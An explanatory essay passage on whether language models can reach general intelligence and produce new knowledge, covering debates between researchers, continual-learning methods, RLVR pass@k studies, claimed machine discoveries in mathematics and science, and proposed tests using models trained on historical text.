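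Benson-Tilsen's response was that the small models do much worse than current ones, so he didn't see the point. The results weaken the claim that transformers can't learn language efficiently. But many of the tests involve tasks such as choosing between "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim", and a system could become excellent at these without forming a useful new concept. Nobody has shown that the same methods would produce a model that reasons like GPT-4, and a child doesn't hear the same 100 million words hundreds of times.

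### What would count against the argument

Demski asked what concrete predictions followed from the argument, and a commenter on the 2023 essay had wanted a list of things that AI would not be able to do soon. Benson-Tilsen named three that he thought language models would probably not do in the next few years:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human colleagues
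- do insightful science on their own
- match current language models after training on 300 times less data.

He added that he should perhaps have written 1,000 or 3,000 times in the last prediction, because he doubts that a model could match current ones after reading ten times as much as a well-read person has by the age of 40. One three-hundredth of Llama 3's data would be 50 billion tokens. Someone who reads a 100,000-word book every week from age 10 to 40 reads about 156 million words, and ten times that is only about 2 billion tokens.

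So his view can be refuted, despite the complaint that it can't, but his predictions are loose enough that people can argue about whether a concept is interesting or whether a system came up with it on its own. In the discussion of his 2023 essay, he also warned that someone could meet the data target by training a small model on the internal activity of a large one, which would pass on what the large model had learned from its much larger data set.

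He doesn't think a benchmark could do better. A benchmark needs tasks that are short, similar to one another and easy to score, and developers can train for exactly those tasks. He points out that people constantly rely on judgements they couldn't turn into a bet, as when a court decides what a defendant intended. That is reasonable, but courts also have rules of evidence and a jury that doesn't already hold a view on the case. Without similar safeguards, supporters and opponents can each go on seeing what they expect.

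Demski said he would expect AGI to take longer if models still played unfamiliar video games worse than a child at the end of 2025. The best models still failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, which seems to count against him, but GPT-6 Astra did far better by September. He had already lowered his own estimate for 2030 to about 30% by the end of the debate.

### Continual learning as a test case

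In 2025 continual learning became a popular candidate for the missing piece. In the comments on the debate, one participant argued that the lack of continual learning and long-term memory explained nearly everything language models couldn't do. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was another case of the argument "we just need X".

A chatbot's parameters normally stay frozen while people use it. It can use new information only while that information is in its context, the text it is currently processing. Someone who spends an afternoon teaching it how their office does its accounts will have to start again in a new conversation the next morning. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one.

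A longer context postpones the problem. In 2024 Google put a grammar book of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro, together with a word list and example sentences. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit in such experiments came from the book's translated examples, and very little from its explanations of grammar. Long contexts also require much more computation. A standard transformer compares each token with all earlier ones, which makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n tokens, so a context 1,000 times as long needs about a million times as many.

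With a memory store, the harness saves notes or old conversations and copies relevant ones into the context later. This is a true add-on module, and it works well for facts such as a client's name. But the model can save only what it can put into words, and the network that reads the note has the same concepts as the one that wrote it. In Patel's saxophone example, the written notes passed between pupils are also a memory store, but the pupils can't learn to play from them.

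Only weight updates change the network itself. After some new text, the system adjusts its parameters w by

w′ = w − η∇ℓ(w)

where ℓ is the loss on the new text, ∇ℓ shows how each parameter affects it, and η sets the size of the step. This is how models learn in the first place. The difficulty is that the same parameters also store everything else. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other digits, and then to add 2. After a single round of practice with the twos, it could no longer do the ones properly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

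Several recent methods reduce it or make the updates more useful:

- In June 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that helped. Without the passage in view, the model then answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. As it studied more passages, it still forgot earlier ones.
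- In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used a network with a large set of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new fact used unusually heavily. The model's score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the parameters.
- In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues had a model keep training on a long text while it read. They had also chosen its starting parameters so that such updates would help. It predicted text as well as a standard transformer at contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, where it ran 2.7 times as fast, but it was much worse at finding a single detail.
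- In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues showed a model worked examples, then trained it to answer in the same way without them. One model learned several skills in succession without losing the earlier ones.

Each of these methods changes the model or its training rather than attaching a module to an unchanged model. Lin's needs memory slots built into the network, and Tandon and Dalal's changes the pretraining objective. Yet they all keep gradient descent and most of the transformer, and they came from ordinary research. If lasting memory is all that is missing, it seems developers can redesign models in steps to provide it.

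The results don't address Benson-Tilsen's objection, however, because he had already written in 2023 that a language model would lack something even if its training never stopped. People pick up new analogies quickly and rework their concepts to suit them, but he expected continual training to add only more partial concepts, slowly and from a lot of data. The experiments measured whether models retained facts and skills and how well they predicted text. A suitable test would let a system work in an unfamiliar field for months and then check whether it had formed ideas that made later problems in that field easier.

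### Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever

In autumn 2025 three well-known researchers, often cited together as sceptics about language models, gave Patel different answers about what they thought was missing.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the most radical version of this argument. He said that language models imitate what people say and have no goal in the world, so nothing that happens can show them that they were wrong. He thought an intelligent system should learn continually from its own experience from the start, with no separate training phase. He also thought someone who understood how a squirrel learns would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He therefore considered continual learning the whole design and thought it was a mistake to add it to a language model.

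Sutton also wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay that supporters of scaling like to quote. It argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Benson-Tilsen points out that someone still has to come up with the general methods. Sutton's claim that nothing can correct a language model fits pretraining better than later training, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model goals and feedback when it fails, though that correction also stops when training ends.

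Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away. He listed several shortcomings, including the lack of continual learning and a poor ability to use computers as people do, and called them difficult but solvable. When he wrote an unusual program, coding models kept trying to turn it into the standard kind that was common in their training data. He suspected that models memorize too much, and suggested keeping a small "cognitive core" that can think and looks up facts. His list consists of components and improvements, so he belongs with those who expect slow but continuous progress.

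Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, came closest to claiming a missing principle. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. To illustrate this, he described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first.

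Sutskever accepts that evolution could explain the difference in sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. The argument is good, though mathematics may reuse older abilities, such as keeping track of objects and places. Sutskever said he had ideas about the principle behind this way of learning but couldn't discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

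### How soon a new idea might come

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that AGI could still come soon even if Benson-Tilsen and Sutskever are right that a principle is missing. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, 16 and 9 years before he wrote, and asks how long we should expect to wait for another advance of that size.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a time t will probably last about as long again. The reasoning is that we are equally likely to be at any point in the gap between two advances. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap, in which case the remaining wait is at most a third of the time that has already passed. In general, the chance that the next advance comes within x years is

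P = x/(t + x)

| Last advance of the same size | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander gives the figures for the first two rows. The last row applies his formula to another date on his list of landmarks, showing how much the result depends on the choice of comparison. He thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks and probably deep learning, so he sees no need to go back before 2010. Someone who believes, like Sutton, that the whole approach is wrong would not accept that.

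The formula also gives the wait for a single advance, while Benson-Tilsen expects several to be necessary. If two successive waits were independent and each had a 25% chance of lasting three years or less, the chance of both being that short would be about 6%.

Alexander accepts that later ideas may be harder to find, but says that the number of researchers has grown enormously and that AI systems will add to it. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the computing power now exists. If language models stopped improving, he expects laboratories would be confused for a few months, try the alternatives they already had, and carry on from the same point. Benson-Tilsen would reply that most of the new researchers are scaling up and varying existing ideas, and that insights which build on one another can't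 all be found at once.

Alexander's estimate is too rough to support a forecast for any particular year. But it does show that even if language models can't become AGI, AGI isn't necessarily far away. Byrnes, who believes in an undiscovered learning algorithm, also thinks it could arrive with little warning.

Sam Altman has also suggested that a major idea remains to be found. In a 2026 talk he said he would bet on "another new architecture", as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, an earlier kind of recurrent network. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as an admission and contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

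In the passage that Marcus quotes with several cuts, Altman doesn't say that AGI depends on the new architecture. The comparison with transformers also suggests a smaller advance than finding a missing principle of thought. Kaplan and his colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as transformers, but fell behind on later tokens because they made poorer use of the preceding text. The transformer was a better way to do the same task, and developers trained it by the same method. Altman also recommended using AI to look for the transformer's successor, as Demski expects people to do.

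## New knowledge as the test, 2024–2026

A language model that answers a question correctly may have worked out the answer or learned it from text. It can't have copied an answer that nobody had before, so both sides have come to treat new knowledge as the most telling test. Benson-Tilsen predicted that language models would probably not do insightful science on their own in the next few years. Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, who argued in Nature that human-level AI already exists, made revolutionary discovery the highest of their three levels of evidence. Even Deutsch, who distrusts tests of behaviour, accepted Altman's example of a model that works out quantum gravity.

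An answer can be new without being much of a discovery. As Abram Demski pointed out in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Failing the test also proves little, since most people never make a scientific discovery and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

### Rising ceilings

Demski began that debate by saying it would be an odd coincidence if progress in AI stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it wouldn't be odd at all, because people wrote the text that the models learn from. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he had stated it. He then argued that developers have already raised the ceiling twice:

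- In pretraining, a model learns to imitate human text. At best it can do what people can produce a lot of text about.
- Training on human ratings rewards the better of several answers. The ceiling is now what people can recognise as good, which is often more than they can write.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no human judge. The ceiling is what a checker can verify.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people can work out in their heads which two primes multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A program can also check answers that no person would have found.

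Demski expects models to stay below these limits in practice. Raters often work quickly, and the network learns to imitate their ratings only imperfectly. Training with a checker directly improves performance only on tasks the checker can check, although he expects some of the improvement to carry over to other tasks.

A high ceiling also doesn't help a model that never succeeds during training, because reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training allows it eight, its chance of succeeding even once is about 0.0008%. And nobody has a program that can check whether a question is worth asking or a concept is worth having.

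### Everything that follows from what people know

Demski's deductive closure is everything that follows from what people already know. It is one estimate of how far a model could get by starting from human knowledge. His inductive closure adds whatever someone could generalise from known cases and everything that follows from those generalisations, with both steps repeated indefinitely.

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson made something close to a deduction of this sort by reading medical papers. Some reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and numb, tend to have more viscous blood. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with the syndrome, and a small clinical trial later supported him. A model that has read all of medicine could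 presumably make many such connections.

Finding useful combinations of facts is harder. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs and 170 quadrillion groups of three, and nearly all of these yield nothing useful. In mathematics, the deductive closure of the axioms contains every theorem that anyone can prove from them. Fermat's Last Theorem was in it throughout the more than 350 years that mathematicians took to prove it. So the closure includes discoveries that Benson-Tilsen would say require new concepts, and Demski still has to show that a system could reach them without forming such concepts.

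Induction has a similar problem, because many rules fit the same cases. If a function turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 4 and 6, it may be doubling them, or it may be

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

which gives 14 for 4 instead of 8. People usually consider doubling first. A system that generalises well needs some way of deciding which rules deserve attention, and whether models have a good enough one is part of the dispute.

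Benson-Tilsen compared the use of human text to opening a dam upstream. The water has risen quickly, but the dam is now fully open, so he thinks it is a mistake to extrapolate the rise. Demski replied that the water may break the next dam, because models that only combine existing research could still speed up the search for new methods.

Demski thinks that if a model trained on proofs keeps improving, it will eventually have to invent abstractions in its written reasoning to deal with the problem it is working on. He supposes Benson-Tilsen expects it to memorise how to prove more and more theorems instead.

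### Connecting the dots

Demski's main evidence that models can already generalise in this way was Treutlein and colleagues' experiment with the unnamed city, from *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No example named or described the hidden city.

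Distances to three known points are normally enough to fix a place on a globe. After training on about 5,000 examples for each place, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the city's country and food without writing out any reasoning first. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them, again with no written reasoning, the model essentially failed.

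In another experiment, the model learned from the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Each function's name was a random string of letters. When asked what a function did, the model could often write a correct definition, though it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. It also correctly defined some functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which are unlikely to appear often in its pretraining text.

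Benson-Tilsen objected that the model only attached a label to a concept it already had. Even x + 883 combines familiar parts.

One of the experiments partly addresses his point, because it gave the model no name to attach anything to. Each training example came from one of two functions, chosen at random, and nothing in it identified the function or revealed that there were two. The model later picked out the right pair of functions more often than chance, though its accuracy was poor. It had therefore inferred something about how the examples were generated, but both functions were familiar. A test for a new concept would have to hide a structure that the model couldn't describe in a few words it already knew.

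Demski and Benson-Tilsen are closer on this than their language suggests. Demski described Benson-Tilsen as believing that models have no fluid intelligence at all. Benson-Tilsen corrected him, saying that a trained model probably has a tiny amount. They still disagree about how much models have and whether it will grow.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the highest of Demski's three ceilings. Its critics say it only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably and doesn't give it new ones.

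Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

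A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. This means that a model can look hopeless on a single attempt and still solve nearly everything within 256. An invented example with 100 problems shows how training could improve one score and reduce the other:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 1% on all 100 problems | 80% on 70 problems, 0% on the other 30 |
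| Problems solved on the first attempt, on average | 1 | 56 |
| Problems solved within 256 attempts, on average | 92 | 70 |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

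Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 elementary problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The original model also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already within the original models' range.

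Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend that range. But the student copies its new methods from the teacher, so an explanation of new knowledge still has to cover where the teacher's methods came from.

### Evidence that it can

Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the opposite in a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems, including logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the original model failed however many attempts it got, while the trained model nearly always succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. In mathematics, where it was already strong, the trained model's results with many attempts sometimes stayed the same or got worse.

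These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models in fields they had seen a lot of during pretraining, and left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL's clearest gains were on artificial puzzles, where the models had more left to learn.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how a model can gain and lose abilities at the same time. Training usually gives a model about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the best estimate of the model's success rate p on that problem is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. Further practice on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it makes the model concentrate on a few favoured solutions, which can lower its success on other problems. In their experiment, success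 on the first attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth round of training, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then tracked individual problems. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but even more became unsolvable, so the gains did not show in the total. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Because there were no correct answers to reinforce, that training could only make wrong answers less likely.

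A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails 256 times. If its chance of success is one in a thousand per attempt, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Some of the problems that Chen and colleagues counted as newly solvable may therefore have been solvable all along, but with a low success rate. Their experiment in which they chose what to train on is stronger evidence, since chance alone wouldn't favour one choice over another.

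Several later papers support one side or the other on narrower points. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's answers but did not reshape its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to preserve a model's ability to solve problems that it could sometimes solve before training, but says that extending the range of problems it can solve takes something else, such as search, tools or a teacher. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that reinforcement learning can extend this range if the problems follow a planned order, or curriculum.

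### Why "already there" can mislead

Practising old skills can bring new results within reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by the same compounding of errors that LeCun described. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed 12% of the time:

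0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001, but 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The model has learned no new type of step, yet it can now solve a problem that it practically never solved before.

In a strict sense, every text is within a language model's range, because the model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible token. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. We therefore need to specify how many attempts we allow before we can say that a model already had an ability. Yue and colleagues allow a few hundred or a thousand, which is reasonable for asking what a developer could get out of a model by sampling, but doesn't mark a boundary between having an idea and lacking it.

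Before training, AlphaGo Zero played Go almost at random, so it already had a tiny chance of playing any brilliant game. Reinforcement learning only changed the probabilities of its moves, but nobody would say it had known how to play all along. If training raised a model's chance of writing down a new theory from one in a trillion to one in ten, we should call that learning too.

The experiments so far raise doubts about one fairly short form of training on familiar problems, but they give little reason to think that reinforcement learning cannot produce new knowledge. The discoveries that the large laboratories claim are an easier way to judge whether their training has produced any.

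### Machine discoveries in mathematics

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose changes to a program. Another program scores each changed version, and the system keeps the best ones and repeats. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires. Anyone can confirm this by working through the algebra.

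A commenter on the debate cited AlphaEvolve as evidence against Benson-Tilsen. He replied that he would expect many gains in areas where a system can work through a lot of algebra, and that he doesn't think they indicate much about AGI. In the debate he had suggested that a performance by current AI can have at most two of three qualities: interesting, better than people's, and general. AlphaEvolve's result fits this description, since it is new and better than what people had, but the method works only where a program can score each attempt.

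Some claims of new knowledge have failed because the results were already published. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers, which was useful and might have taken a person weeks.

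Epoch AI has since put together a FrontierMath Erdős set of 68 open problems. In a run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them, or 3%. This result is hard to judge because nobody has given mathematicians the same budget for the same problems. Experts have failed for decades to solve some Erdős problems, while others are open mainly because few people have tried them. The two solutions disprove the claim that models can never settle an open question, but they are too few to show what separates the problems models can solve from those they can't.

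OpenAI has made much larger claims. In September 2026 it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. According to The Next Web, the manuscripts include work on the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, two famous subjects in pure mathematics. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

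The manuscripts therefore differ in how much we can trust them. A proof that Lean accepts is very unlikely to contain a wrong step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript's title. Someone also has to check that nobody had proved it before, a need that GPT-5's answers to Erdős problems had shown. Where there is no Lean proof, we have only OpenAI's word that the result is correct until other mathematicians have read the argument. Even if only a tenth of the manuscripts are both correct and new, that would be about 70 results from one model.

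Mathematics is also where Demski's account predicts the fastest progress, because a program can check proofs no matter how hard they were to find. Success there is weaker evidence about fields where answers are harder to check.

### Discoveries in science

In biology, Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

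Laboratory work can establish whether the enzymes do what Anthropic says, but not whose idea it was. If the text Claude worked from included the Copenhagen group's findings, Claude's part could be small even if the biology is entirely correct. To judge Claude's part, outsiders would need the full record of what the researchers gave the model and what it proposed. Altman's quantum gravity test would require the same kind of record, and companies have commercial reasons not to publish it.

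In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

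Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have favored their own approach. But the agents started with a question experts had already chosen, which is often a large part of the work, and they could write and run all the code they needed. What they produced still didn't satisfy the people who knew the question best. This suggests that success at the parts of research a program can check doesn't guarantee good judgment about which experiments matter and what they show.

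### Proofs, questions and concepts

People use "discovery" for several achievements that need separate evidence. The history of Fermat's Last Theorem includes three of them:

- Andrew Wiles proved a stated claim. In the 1990s he proved enough of an existing conjecture about certain curves for Fermat's theorem to follow.
- Yutaka Taniyama chose a question. In 1955 he asked whether two apparently unrelated areas of mathematics were connected, and his question developed into the conjecture that Wiles later worked on.
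- Ernst Kummer formed a concept that others adopted. In the 1840s he introduced "ideal numbers" to repair the failure of unique factorisation in some number systems. Richard Dedekind turned them into what mathematicians now call ideals, which they use throughout algebra.

The achievements overlap, since Wiles also had to develop new methods. But the best-verified machine results are all of the first type. People posed the Erdős problems and decided that AlphaEvolve should look for ways to use fewer multiplications. When another commenter asked whether solutions to open problems had changed his mind, Benson-Tilsen answered that they had changed it very little, or that it was hard to tell. He thinks that inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting is a narrower achievement than proving something nobody has proved.

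Novelty is easy to produce. He offered to write a short program that prints definitions of the form "a space in which every part with property P also has property Q". With a list of 100 properties, it would print 9,900 definitions. Some would be new and a few might be useful, but the program couldn't identify the useful ones. He said he would be impressed by a model that had been the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature.

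A good concept shortens other work, and researchers can measure by how much. Suppose a definition takes 200 words and saves 50 words in each proof that uses it. Four proofs make up for its length, and 100 proofs save 4,800 words overall. Researchers could look through OpenAI's Lean proofs for definitions that the model introduced, and count how often those definitions shorten proofs of other results. This measure would be crude, but it would at least separate a useful concept from one of the 9,900.

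Other people can take years to adopt a new concept. Évariste Galois's work on equations, which became the basis of group theory, wasn't published until 1846, 14 years after he died. If a model formed a concept of that importance in 2026, we might not know it for years. The lack of widely adopted machine concepts is therefore only weak evidence that models can't form new concepts.

### Removing a concept from the training text

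Arguments about who had an idea first would be easier to settle if a model had never read about the idea. In a comment, Benson-Tilsen suggested removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training text, while leaving in ordinary momentum and rotation. Researchers could then give the model some examples and see whether it could reason about the missing quantity. For an object moving in a circle, angular momentum is

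L = mvr

where m is its mass, v its speed and r its distance from the centre. It stays constant unless something twists the object, which is why skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms.

Nick_Tarleton, in *All of Nick_Tarleton's Comments + Replies*, predicted that a current or near-future reasoning model would pass. He said he would be surprised if a model given several problems involving angular momentum didn't notice the common quantity and then answer questions about it. He admitted he had no real empirical basis for this prediction.

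Benson-Tilsen then withdrew much of his proposal, saying that he wouldn't be very surprised by such a result either and that it wasn't quite what he had in mind. If both sides expect a model to pass, a pass can't show which side is right. Tarleton's version also has someone who knows about angular momentum select the problems. A model that finds what the five problems have in common has done less than a physicist who first had to realise that they belonged together.

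Benson-Tilsen also saw that he hadn't said what to remove. Textbooks now define angular momentum with the cross product, an operation on two vectors, but physicists had worked on the subject in great detail before anyone described that operation explicitly. Leaving the cross product in would give the model a tool that earlier physicists didn't have, but taking it out would also damage much of the model's knowledge of other physics.

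Older science causes the same difficulty. Kepler found in 1609 that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The rate is the planet's angular momentum divided by twice its mass, so his law already implies that angular momentum is constant, although it doesn't use the term. A search for "angular momentum" would therefore leave his law in the training text. Benson-Tilsen concluded that most concepts are spread over a long history like this one, which makes them hard to remove cleanly.

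### Hassabis's relativity test

Training a system only on knowledge from before a discovery, then testing whether it can make that discovery, avoids having to decide which sentences contain an idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cut-off date. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and predicted that gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved spaces was already decades old. With a cut-off in 1904, the system would have to discover far more by itself.

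The test has one big advantage, which is that the old text contains a way to check the answer. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. General relativity gives the extra turn per orbit as

Δφ = 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, a the average of Mercury's greatest and least distances from the sun, and e a measure of how stretched its orbit is. The result is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. A system that derived this figure from a simple principle, without adjusting anything to fit, would have strong evidence that the principle was right.

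Success would be hard to dismiss as copying, provided that nobody had steered the system towards the answer. Failure would be much less informative, because thousands of physicists had access to the same literature in 1911 and almost none came close. A fairer test would use hundreds of smaller discoveries from the years after the cut-off and compare how many the system reached with how many a typical scientist of the time might have reached.

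### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained models that could be tested this way, though so far mostly for other purposes. In December 2025 Daniel Göttlich and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text. The earliest training cut-off is 1913. The group intends the models mainly for historians, who could use them to explore how people wrote and thought before they knew what would happen next.

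In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on about 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They showed it a few short programs in Python, a language that didn't exist in 1930, and asked it to write others. It solved only a small share of the problems, mostly with one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, it wrote the decoding function by replacing addition with subtraction. That took some grasp of how to undo an operation, but it was a small step from the example.

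Keeping later knowledge out proved difficult. Despite the researchers' filtering, talkie reproduced some facts about the Second World War. A misdated book or a modern editor's footnote in an old one can introduce such facts. Developers have also used current models to help turn historical ones into chatbots, which can introduce later ideas too. A single leaked page about relativity could ruin a test of whether a model can discover the theory.

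Michael Hla came closer to Hassabis's proposal in 2026, with a small model he had trained on text from before 1900. He described landmark experiments to it and asked what they meant. Some of its answers pointed in the right direction, such as that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but he thought the model was too small to reason well. By choosing the experiments, he had also done part of the physicists' work for it. With enough attempts, almost any model will occasionally produce a sentence that looks prophetic to someone who knows what came next. This is another form of the pass@k problem, because if one answer in 256 is right and a modern reader picks it out, the reader has supplied the judgement that the discovery required.

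Poor results from these models can't show that language models are incapable of discovery, because the models are weak in other ways too. Llama 3 had nearly 60 times as much training text as talkie, and software often misreads old print. Researchers can partly correct for this by training a second model of the same size on the same amount of modern text, as Levine and his colleagues did. If the modern model can't follow an explanation of relativity, we shouldn't expect the historical model to invent it.

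Researchers could also run the experiment with current models, because each has a training cut-off. They could collect several hundred results published after a model's cut-off and give the model only the earlier literature. They could then ask it which questions to pursue and how to answer them, and have specialists judge its proposals alongside those of scientists without knowing which were which. Leaks would remain possible, because some ideas circulate in talks and drafts before publication. But the model would have the benefit of its full training, and the test would include choosing the questions, which people did for the Erdős problems and the agents' NeurIPS papers.
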